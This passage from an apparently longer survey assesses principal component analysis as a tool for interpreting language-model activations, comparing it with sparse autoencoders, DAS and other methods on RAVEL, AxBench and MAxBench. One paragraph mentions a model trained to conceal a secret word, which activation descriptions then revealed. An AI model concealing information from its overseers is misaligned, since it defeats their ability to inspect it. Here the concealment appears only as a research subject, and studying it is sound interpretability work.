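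Along this component, the text becomes more formal and its subject changes from leisure to official business. A reader would probably label the component "formality", but it could track the subject instead. Two more passages could distinguish these explanations. "My landlord is being such a pain about the rent" is casual but concerns a tenancy, while "We request the pleasure of your company at dinner" is formal but concerns leisure. The invitation should have the higher coordinate if the component tracks formality, and the complaint should if it tracks the subject.

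Showing several passages at each point also helps, since a property they all share is less likely to be a coincidence. More passages don't help when the whole collection is unusual.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest a different meaning in each dataset. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They represented each of 624,712 sentences by the final-layer activation at a marker token, then looked up the sentences with the highest values on a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked what songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or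 briefcase.

Any one of these sets would have suggested a clear label for the neuron. Bolukbasi and his co-authors call this an interpretability illusion, and they found it in random directions as well as neurons. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time without knowing whether they were top-scoring or randomly selected. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons and 82 percent of the random directions, compared with 14 percent of the random selections. A clear pattern in a PC's top passages therefore doesn't show that PCA has found anything special.

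The illusion has several causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction has a consistent meaning elsewhere. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns, with one recording 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

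Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a method that uses the whole range of a direction. They divided the sentences into five equal groups by their value on a neuron, then checked whether each word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady change, compared with 1.7 percent when the groups were in random order. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady change in all four datasets, but this is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some directions have a meaning that carries over between kinds of text.

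The same count would work for PCs if the investigator doesn't refit PCA on each dataset, which would change the components as well as the passages. It is better to fit the components once on a mixture of sources, then read each source separately. In BERT, a linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy, so a leading component of the mixture might mainly separate the sources. Reading them separately would reveal this, because the passages within each source would show no consistent change along that component.

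### Constructed prompts and lists of tokens

A collection of passages contains only what people happened to write. An investigator can instead construct a prompt that produces a chosen coordinate. One approach is to replace tokens one at a time. If g is the gradient of the coordinate with respect to a token's starting vector e, then replacing that token with one whose starting vector is e′ changes the coordinate by roughly

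(e′ − e)·g

The search tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. It can aim for either end of the component or for a point in between.

This approximation is unreliable because tokens are far apart, so each replacement must be checked with the full model. The search also controls only one coordinate and may end in a string of unrelated tokens. Such a string shows that some input can reach the coordinate, but it may be little help in predicting when ordinary text will. Penalising improbable text makes the prompts more readable, but the penalty then partly determines what they contain.

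Vocabulary projection requires no inputs and multiplies the direction v by the model's final matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Moving along v promotes the highest-scoring tokens and suppresses the lowest-scoring ones. Both groups of tokens matter for a PC because PCA does not determine which end is positive.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied this to an SAE direction in the last layer of a small language model. The top tokens were all versions of a closing parenthesis, which matched the contexts where the direction was active. But the tokens that a direction promotes can differ from the text that activates it. Another direction was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of a following "s", so someone who saw only the promoted tokens would probably have labelled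 it "the letter s".

The method is less informative in earlier layers, because later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output. Any direction, even a random one, has ten highest-scoring tokens, so a component's list is informative only if it looks more coherent than the lists for random directions. The list also contains only single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this limit by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and comparing that direction with the activation.

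### Labels scored by prediction

A language model has thousands of components across its layers, too many for people to read. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore used an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons.

1. Record a direction's activation on each token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale it to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask it to explain when the direction is active.
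3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones.
4. Take the correlation between the predicted and actual activations as the score.

A score of 1 means that the label predicts the activations perfectly. Typical scores are much lower. For example, the first five SAE directions in one layer of Pythia-70M scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

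Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE directions with PCs, ICA components, individual coordinates and random directions in the model's residual stream, using 150 of each. In the early layers, SAE directions scored far higher on average than any other kind. The advantage shrank in deeper layers. ICA matched the SAE in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE did barely better than the alternatives. The 2023 comparison used one of the first SAEs for a language model, so it doesn't show how PCA compares with current SAEs.

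Interpretability also varies between components, which the average doesn't show. An earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reports that in an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 PCs tended to be highly interpretable, while later PCs were no more interpretable than neurons. This is the closest result in language models to the AlexNet finding, and it suggests that only a small set of leading components is readable.

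However, some of those high scores may come from how the fragments were chosen. Suppose a direction has an average activation of 8 in the top fragments and 2 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each fragment. A label such as "numbers" might let GPT-3.5 predict 8 for every token in the top fragments and 2 for every token in the random ones. The score would be 0.83, although the label explains none of the variation within a fragment. The post describes this problem in the residual stream, where some coordinates stayed high throughout passages full of numbers. Scores for PCs that track the topic or format of a whole passage would be inflated in the same way.

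Scoring on random fragments alone removes this advantage. All scores fell, but the SAE directions still did better than the alternatives, particularly in early layers. Cunningham and his co-authors also checked whether PCs scored poorly because they are active on so many tokens. Limiting the number of PCs active on each token to the number of active SAE directions closed only a small part of the gap.

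The procedure also puts PCs at a disadvantage because GPT-4 explains only the highest activations, so its label describes only one end of the component. In the invented example, GPT-4 would receive the contracts but not the casual messages, and might reasonably answer "legal language". A fairer test would include fragments from the whole range and have GPT-4 describe what changes across them.

Even a good score doesn't establish that a label is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that prediction can't distinguish a label that captures what a direction represents from one that captures something correlated with it, which may fail on new data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), automated scores did not distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights, so a high score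 may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

### Descriptions written from the activation

The label in the scoring procedure comes from example texts, but other methods give a language model the activation itself. The simplest insert it into a prompt in place of a word and ask what the word means. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that their accuracy can change by about 10 percentage points when the question is reworded.

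Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, turns an activation h into a few short pieces of text. A reconstructor, a shortened copy of the same model, turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Both first learn from written summaries. Training then rewards descriptions that make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

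As with SAEs, this training favours properties with high variance, so the descriptions could miss the same low-variance properties as the leading PCs.

Fraser-Taliente and his co-authors tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned this rhyme. They changed the rhyme in the description to "mouse", reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the description contained information that affects the output.

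But descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that never appeared in the text. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, and so are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Šekrst and Geld raise a deeper objection: successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

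The evidence is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. But Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with long training the descriptions became less useful for two of their tests even as reconstruction kept improving. One test checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem, and the other whether they revealed the period in which a book was written.

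The main difficulty for PCA is that these autoencoders describe a whole activation, and it is impossible to tell which part of it led to which words. A PC is only a direction of change, v, from the average activation, μ. An investigator could pass μ + tv to the verbaliser for several values of t and compare the descriptions, but these artificial vectors may not resemble real activations. Adding multiples of v to real activations produces inputs closer to those the verbaliser was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing did this with vectors for 58 known concepts and checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concepts. The descriptions did so more reliably when the autoencoder was applied to a layer near the one where they had added the vector.

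*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer still, because it applies the method to differences between activations. It subtracts a model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, and the resulting descriptions revealed the word in most cases. In analogies built by adding and subtracting activations, however, the descriptions mostly named the target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A description of a PC could likewise omit one end, so it makes sense to describe v and −v separately.

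Researchers could also use the reconstructor to check a proposed label. If "formal" and "casual" are the right names for the two ends of a component, descriptions that differ only in those words should produce vectors whose difference points roughly along v. None of these studies reports such a test for PCs. Compute is a further limit, since each description takes about 500 tokens to generate.

### Tests with human readers

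The largest human study of alternatives to neurons again used images. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 participants for three experiments on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, next to nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

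| Network and experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8 percent | 83.5 percent |
| ResNet50, matched subjects | 76.2 percent | 85.1 percent |
| VGG16, matched subjects | 77.1 percent | 81.5 percent |

The original design had a flaw that matters even more for text. If all the activating images show one kind of animal and the contrasting images show another, participants can succeed by recognising the animal without noticing the pattern that activates the direction. Colin and his co-authors therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories, though they think this only partly solved the problem. With this change, the advantage of learned directions in ResNet50 grew from about 5 to 9 percentage points.

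The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative weights and so differs considerably from PCA. The study supports looking beyond single neurons, but it doesn't show that PCs are the right replacement. For language, Colin and his co-authors cite Bricken and colleagues, one of whom rated 162 neurons and SAE directions and found the SAE directions much more interpretable. Neither study tested how well people understand PCs in a language model.

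Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the test that Dey and colleagues used for AlexNet, in which people tell an ordered row from a shuffled one. They would fit PCs on one set of texts and take passages from another. For each PC, they would choose five passages at fixed percentiles, all of similar length and from the same source, with the relevant token marked. Participants would see the passages in the correct order and in a shuffled order, and choose the row that changes consistently. The shuffled row can't be the exact reverse of the correct one, because a reversed row is also correctly ordered.

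Five passages per row keep the reading manageable, but any one row could be misleading by chance, so each PC would need several rows with different passages. About 200 independent judgements would distinguish 60 percent accuracy from guessing in most experiments. The same participants should judge rows for neurons, SAE directions and random directions. Choosing passages by percentile shows every direction across the full range of its own values, which avoids the advantage that high-variance directions may have had in the AlexNet display.

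Success would show that readers can see an order, but they might be following the passages' subject, as in Colin's first experiment, or a pattern confined to one dataset, as in BERT. To test for this, the first group could write down what changes along the row, and a second group could use only that description to order passages from a different source. Guessing would put five passages in the correct order once in 120 attempts. If the second group did much better than that, the description would hold beyond the texts it was based on.

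## Interventions and benchmark comparisons in language models

People can agree on what a component represents even if it has no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, an investigator has to change the activation along the component while the model is running and check whether the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Let V be a matrix whose columns are the k components under test. The part of a vector y that lies in the subspace they span is its projection

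P y = V Vᵀ y

Here Vᵀy is the list of y's coordinates on the k components, and multiplying by V turns the list back into a vector. The usual interventions are then:

- Ablation replaces x with x − P(x − μ), which sets the k coordinates to their averages.
- Steering replaces x with x + αv, where v is a direction and the number α sets how far to push and which way.
- Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, A and B, and replaces x_A with x_A + P(x_B − x_A). The k coordinates now come from B and everything else from A.

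The way a direction is removed can change the result. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image models, removes a direction with h − (v·h)v, which sets its coordinate to zero instead of to the average. If a coordinate averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is 25 standard deviations from the average, and the model may fail because the value is so unusual. *SwordBench* also measures collateral damage, meaning worse performance on inputs that never contained the concept. This check is important for a leading PC, whose coordinate varies on almost every input.

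Steering requires choosing how strongly to intervene, and at which layers and tokens. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) add a vector at every token in every layer and choose the strength separately for each concept and model. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so an investigator who steers with one should try both signs.

Patching avoids the problem of strength because every patched coordinate has a value that occurred on input B. But B's coordinates may never have occurred together with the rest of A's, and this can produce misleading results.

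### The patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with three hidden neurons to demonstrate the problem. For an input x, the neurons have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but dormant (zero for every input), so only the third contributes to the output.

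Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight and ignores h₃. If the second input is x′, the two activations differ by (x′ − x, 0, x′ − x). Projecting this difference onto v adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂. The output therefore changes by 2 × (x′ − x)/2 = x′ − x, exactly as if the experimenter had patched h₃. The patch produces this change by using information from h₁, which the output ignores, to activate h₂, which is normally silent. An experimenter who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores x along v and reads it from there.

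Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in a language model performing indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the gap between the scores of the two names by 46.7 percent, even though patching the layer's whole activation increased it by 8 percent.

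An investigator can check for the illusion by removing the part of v that later layers ignore and patching along what remains. In the three-neuron network this leaves h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the patch has no effect, which reveals the illusion. Makelov and colleagues also compare how much the activations vary along the two parts, since a dormant part will hardly vary. A comparison with the whole-activation patch is less decisive, because the direction they accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation at its site. The size of the change does not reveal the illusion either, since, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

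In 2024 Wu and co-authors replied that such effects can still be meaningful. This is partly right, because a neuron that is dormant on one set of prompts may be active on others, and a patch that activates it reveals a pathway that exists in the network. But the patch still misrepresents how the network processed the original prompts.

PCA offers some protection here. If the activations have variance s along a direction u, and v is a PC with eigenvalue λ, then

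(u·v)² ≤ s/λ

A direction with no variance is therefore perpendicular to every PC with nonzero variance. In the three-neuron network, the only such PC is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which gives no weight to the dormant neuron, and patching it works through h₃ as it should. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most lacks this safeguard. But the safeguard applies only to the data used to fit the PCs, so someone who fits them on general text and then patches a narrow set of prompts could still activate something that is dormant on those prompts.

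### Deleting components to shrink a model

Model compression provides the largest ablation experiments. SliceGPT, the method of Ashkboos and colleagues, rotates the residual stream onto its PCs and deletes the smallest ones. *IrekoGPT* (2026), which builds on it, writes the choice of the d directions to keep as

minimise ‖Z − Z U Uᵀ‖² over matrices U with d perpendicular unit columns

where each row of Z is the activation of one token. The solution is the top d eigenvectors. The formula doesn't subtract the average, so the average activation counts as something to preserve. After each layer, the method builds the projection into the weights before it moves to the next, so later layers are fitted to activations that the earlier deletions have already altered.

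Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B by rotating to the principal components and deleting the last ones. The models kept about 99 percent of their performance on tasks given without examples, while the much smaller Phi-2 kept about 90 percent. Their planned baseline, deleting the rows or columns of the weights with the smallest norm, raised the perplexity into the thousands after only a few deletions, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were guessing among thousands of equally likely tokens. The rotation matters a great deal because the last PC has the least variance of any direction, so deleting it loses less than deleting any single coordinate would.

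SliceGPT deletes only the smallest PCs, so removing a quarter of the parameters may remove a very small share of the variance. Its results therefore show that the bottom PCs matter little per direction, but not whether they matter little per unit of variance. Testing that would require comparing deletions that remove equal amounts of variance. For example, if one leading PC and the whole bottom half of the PCs each accounted for 5 percent of the variance, a fair comparison would delete the single PC in one run and the bottom half in another.

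The small networks with known features suggest that changing low-variance directions would do more damage in such a comparison. The parity feature took a smaller push to flip than the easy feature, and the bracket models failed on new strings after losing dimensions that were small on average. Compression results are also averaged over many tasks, so a good result can hide the loss of a rare ability.

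### RAVEL and the attributes of a city

Deleting PCs shows whether a model can do without them, but not whether any of them represents a particular concept. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test this by patching. Their dataset covers five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with several attributes, such as a city's country, language, continent and time zone. They look for a part of the activation that controls one attribute without affecting the others.

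For example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter patches in the candidate part of the activation from "Tokyo is a large city". If this part represents the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch applied to "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes correctly, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average.

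PCA doesn't use labels, so it doesn't identify which components relate to an attribute such as continent. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the attribute from the PC coordinates, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and patched the PCs with large enough weights. They chose SAE directions in the same way. The strongest competing method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by patching it during training and adjusting it until the output changes as intended. A related method learns a mask that selects individual neurons.

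The scores below are percentages for Llama2-7B, each at the method's best layer:

| Method | What the labels are used for | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the whole activation | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | choosing components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | choosing directions | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | finding the subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | training on patching results | 52.2 | 49.8 |
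| DAS | training on patching results | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to spare other attributes | training on patching results | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA did slightly worse than patching everything. It also did no better than a patch that does nothing, which would score about 50 because it would leave every other attribute intact (an Iso score near 1) and almost never change the target (a Cause score near 0). The SAE did no better than this baseline either, and only the two versions of DAS beat it by more than five points.

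PCA mixes correlated features, as derived earlier, so it should have trouble separating a city's country from its language and continent, which the country largely determines. Some attributes may also be inseparable in the model itself. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude.

The method for choosing principal components may have contributed to PCA's weaker result. They were chosen with a classifier, which finds components from which an attribute can be read, whereas the neuron mask was trained on the effects of patching. The two methods therefore differed both in their directions and in how those directions were selected, so the 12-point gap between them can't be attributed to the directions alone.

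### AxBench and the cost of using one direction

RAVEL lets each method use many dimensions, whereas *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives most methods a single direction per concept. These methods must use that direction both to detect whether a passage contains the concept and to steer the model towards the concept while it answers an unrelated instruction.

The experimenters took 500 concepts from a catalogue of SAE directions for two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept they generated 144 training examples, half of which contained it. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean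 of these ratings, which is close to zero if any one of them is.

| Method | Labels | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both jobs | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE direction chosen with the training examples | for the choice | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE direction from the catalogue | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
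| PCA on differences between pairs | no | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | no | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | no training | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA's average detection score combines about 0.71 on the smaller model with 0.56 and 0.62 at the two layers of the larger one, which are not far above chance. A classifier that used only word counts, and no activations, averaged 0.914.

PC1 probably did badly because the concepts accounted for too little of the variance. With only two groups, C_between is p(1 − p) δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept and p is the share of activations with it. PC1 points along δ only if this term outweighs everything in C_within. With p = 1/2 and δ of length 2, the concept adds a variance of 1, so PC1 will follow an unrelated perpendicular direction if one has more variance than that. Wu and colleagues fitted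 PCA to the positive examples alone, which removes the δ term. Every example then contains the concept, and PC1 can describe only how those examples differ from one another. They report, however, that using all the examples made no significant difference, as would be expected if the concepts contributed little variance.

Other methods also had weak results on AxBench. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered slightly worse than PCA, so a direction that separates two groups well does not necessarily control the output. On the larger model, no steering method worked nearly as well as a plain request in the prompt.

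### Contrast pairs

Many researchers who steer with PCA try to avoid this problem by applying PCA to differences between pairs of activations. Whether that helps depends on how they choose the pairs.

The version in AxBench, linear artificial tomography (LAT), pairs activations at random, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and scales each difference to length 1. If the two activations are independent draws, the covariance of their difference is twice that of a single activation and has the same eigenvectors, so random pairing without the scaling would amount to ordinary PCA. LAT's small advantage in the table probably comes from the scaling, which prevents a few very long vectors from dominating.

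In matched pairs, the two texts differ only in the concept, as in the "Yes" and "No" prompts of Burns and colleagues. Subtracting their activations cancels most of C_within and leaves something close to δ. But if every difference is taken in the same order, with the concept minus without it, the average difference is δ, and standard PCA removes it by subtracting the average first. Reversing the order in a random half of the pairs makes the average zero and brings δ back as variance. The investigator could also skip PCA and use the average difference directly, which is the difference in means.

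Beaglehole and colleagues compared LAT with supervised probes at detecting hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. These are the accuracies at the best single layer:

| Test | LAT | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 77.3 percent | 92.0 percent | 92.8 percent |
| HaluEval, directions transferred to general queries | 80.1 percent | 78.6 percent | 71.0 percent |
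| FAVA | 54.5 percent | 62.6 percent | 57.8 percent |

LAT scored far below the probes on the questions they were trained on, but it outscored both probes when the experimenters reused the directions on a different kind of query. A supervised probe can exploit any regularity that separates the training examples, including an accidental one, and a high-variance direction may be less prone to this. One transfer test is weak evidence for a general rule, and the nonlinear method that Beaglehole and colleagues propose scored higher than LAT in all three rows.

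PC1 can also steer well if the chosen data make one contrast dominant, as the personas did in the Assistant Axis study.

### Locating a variable in the computation

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) combine RAVEL with other tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part of the benchmark scores circuits, and another tests methods for finding where a model stores a given variable. They report that DAS is best at finding variables and that SAE directions are no better than neurons.

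One of the variables comes from multiple-choice questions (MCQA). To answer with the right letter, a model needs to keep track of the position of the correct option in the list, and the test is whether patching the supposed position changes the answer accordingly. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, set the benchmark's scores for PCA and its rivals beside those of their own unsupervised method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA):

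| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Neuron mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
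| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On attributes of cities, PCA and the SAE are within a few points of each other, and PCA is slightly ahead on two of the six. On answer position, PCA beats the SAE by 13 points in one model and 9 in the other, and nearly matches the supervised neuron mask in Llama. This reverses the order in the original RAVEL comparison and in AxBench, where PCA trailed the SAE. A likely reason is that answer position is one of the few things that vary among the multiple-choice prompts, so it accounts for a large share of the variance.

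DAS is still well ahead of PCA in every row. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, describes substantial improvements over DAS from methods that transform the activations nonlinearly.

### Many local subspaces in place of one

The MFA column comes from a method that is a close relative of PCA. Global PCA describes all activations with one centre and one set of directions. Shafran and colleagues instead divide the activation space into thousands of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. An activation in region k is

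x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, z holds the coordinates along them, and ε is noise. The model assigns each activation to regions according to how well they explain it.

The noise term distinguishes this from running PCA separately in each region. Factor analysis gives each coordinate its own noise variance and uses the directions in Wₖ to model variation that several coordinates share. If one of the outlier coordinates described earlier varied independently of the rest, factor analysis would treat its variation as noise, whereas PCA would give it its own component.

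They trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from general text, with ten directions per region. The 8,000-region version has 80,000 directions, so it isn't bound by PCA's limit of one direction per dimension. Training uses no labels. Within a region, any rotation of the ten directions fits equally well, so only the subspace as a whole is meaningful, as with PCs that have tied eigenvalues.

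One region in Llama-3.1-8B covered genres of fiction. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", while moving it along single directions within the region promoted narrower groups, such as television or spy stories. Another region covered only the word "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers.

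MFA scored higher than PCA in seven of the table's eight rows and higher than the SAE in all eight. On continents it even scored slightly higher than DAS. MFA partly relies on labels in this test, because the experimenters used the labelled training data to learn which of its centres and directions to patch. The benchmark treats SAEs the same way.

An ablation on Gemma suggests why global PCA performs so differently on the two kinds of variable. When the experimenters used only the region centres, the scores for continent, language and country stayed at 86, 64 and 59, but the score for answer position dropped from 80 to 39. Continents and languages thus seem to depend on which region an activation is in, while answer position depends on movement within a region. A few perpendicular directions can describe that movement well but are poorly suited to describing membership in thousands of separate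 clusters.

Shafran and colleagues also report that, on average, 96 percent of an MFA description was interpretable, weighted by the length of each part, compared with 29 percent for SAEs. The SAE figure depends on whether an existing, automatically written description fitted the text. For movement within an MFA region, annotators instead judged whether nearby activations had something in common. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poor descriptions of the SAE directions.

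Steering activations towards MFA centres achieved a median score roughly twice that of SAEs and differences in means on Gemma, and about a third higher on Llama, except at one layer. The experimenters scored each centre or SAE direction against its own description, so the methods weren't aiming at the same concepts, and a broad topic may be easier to bring into a sentence than a narrow one.

### MAxBench and concepts with many values

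A concept such as "animals" has many values, and no single direction can point to all of them. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) therefore required each method to identify a region of activations that represents a concept. They tested six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) on four models.

They collected activations just before the model would name an instance, as in "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". PCA turns these into the set of points

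b + Lq

where b is the average of the activations, the columns of L are the first k PCs and q can be any list of k numbers. PCA has to be given activations from the right concept, but it isn't told which animal or country each one belongs to. The experimenters draw random points s from the set and replace the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αs while it answers an ordinary instruction. A language model then rates the responses as in AxBench, with an added score for diversity, so a method that produces only lions is marked down. The final score again runs from 0 to 2.

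| Method | Labels | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | no | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Factor analysis | no | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Differences between class averages | yes | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Linear probe | yes | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| SAE | for the choice | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| MFA | for the choice | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
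| Single difference in means | yes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Random points around the average | no | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | no training | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

PCA ranked near the bottom in AxBench but now performs about as well as the best supervised subspaces. The differences among the top four methods are smaller than the variation between concepts and data splits. PCA outperforms the SAE on every model, and it also outperforms the single difference in means. The diversity score doesn't fully explain this, since on Gemma-3-1B PCA scored 1.21 on the three original ratings alone, compared with 0.41 for the single difference.

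Most of the improvement comes from b, the average that PCA subtracts before it finds any components. Setting b to zero, so that the subspace passed through the origin, lowered the scores of all these methods. Varying the number of PCs between 1 and 16 made little difference. On Gemma-3-1B, even random points scattered around the average in every direction outscored the SAE. The supervised subspaces use the same average, which helps to explain why their scores are so similar.

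On the other three models, the random points did much worse than PCA, and Appapogu and colleagues infer that the directions matter there too. This is plausible, but random noise in thousands of dimensions falls mostly outside the directions in which activations normally vary, and that alone might explain the worse results. Sampling along the same number of random directions through the average would be a fairer control.

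On Gemma-3-1B, sampling from the region found by PCA produced about 64 mentions of animals that weren't in the dataset, so the region held more than the training examples. For days of the week, the experimenters also fitted a closed curve through the averages of the seven days. With all seven days supplied, the curve scored 1.93 and PCA 1.79 on Gemma-3-27B, but on Llama the curve scored 1.71 and PCA 1.78. A method that explicitly models the circle therefore doesn't always steer better than a flat subspace that contains it.

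MFA did worse here than its developers' results would suggest. Appapogu and colleagues selected a single region for each concept, whereas Shafran and colleagues found that a broad concept tends to spread over several neighbouring regions. A set of PCs fitted to all the animals at once can cover these regions together.

### Wrong subspace or wrong axes

PCA may miss the subspace that contains a concept, or it may find the subspace but choose axes within it that don't match the concept. The second problem would be easy to fix by rotating the axes within the subspace.

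Together, AxBench and MAxBench suggest that PCA often performs poorly because only a single axis is used. PC1 alone was poor at both detection and steering, while a region built from PCs and centred on the right average steered about as well as any supervised subspace. Dai and colleagues' belief-state patches are consistent with this, since they moved eight PCs at once and didn't depend on what any one of them meant. The comparison between the two benchmarks is loose, however, because MAxBench also used different concepts, models and intervention methods.

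Rotation alone may not make PCA work well on RAVEL. Even with no limit on the number of PCs selected for each attribute, PCA did no better than patching everything. DAS found a more suitable linear subspace, and its stronger version used only about 4 percent of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 160 directions. That subspace could lie at an angle to all the PCs, in which case no selection of PCs would match it. Answer position is an intermediate case, where PCA beats the SAE but scores 14 to 17 points below DAS.

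PCA can fail to isolate a concept because it finds the wrong subspace or because it chooses the wrong axes within the right one. Researchers could distinguish these failures by running distributed alignment search (DAS) within the span of the first k principal components and comparing the result with DAS on the full activation. If the restricted search did equally well with a small k, PCA would have found the right subspace, and labels would be needed only to choose the axes. If it did worse until k approached the full width of the layer, the concept would lie partly in directions with little variance, and no rotation of the leading components could fully recover it.

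## Principal components in circuits that span several layers

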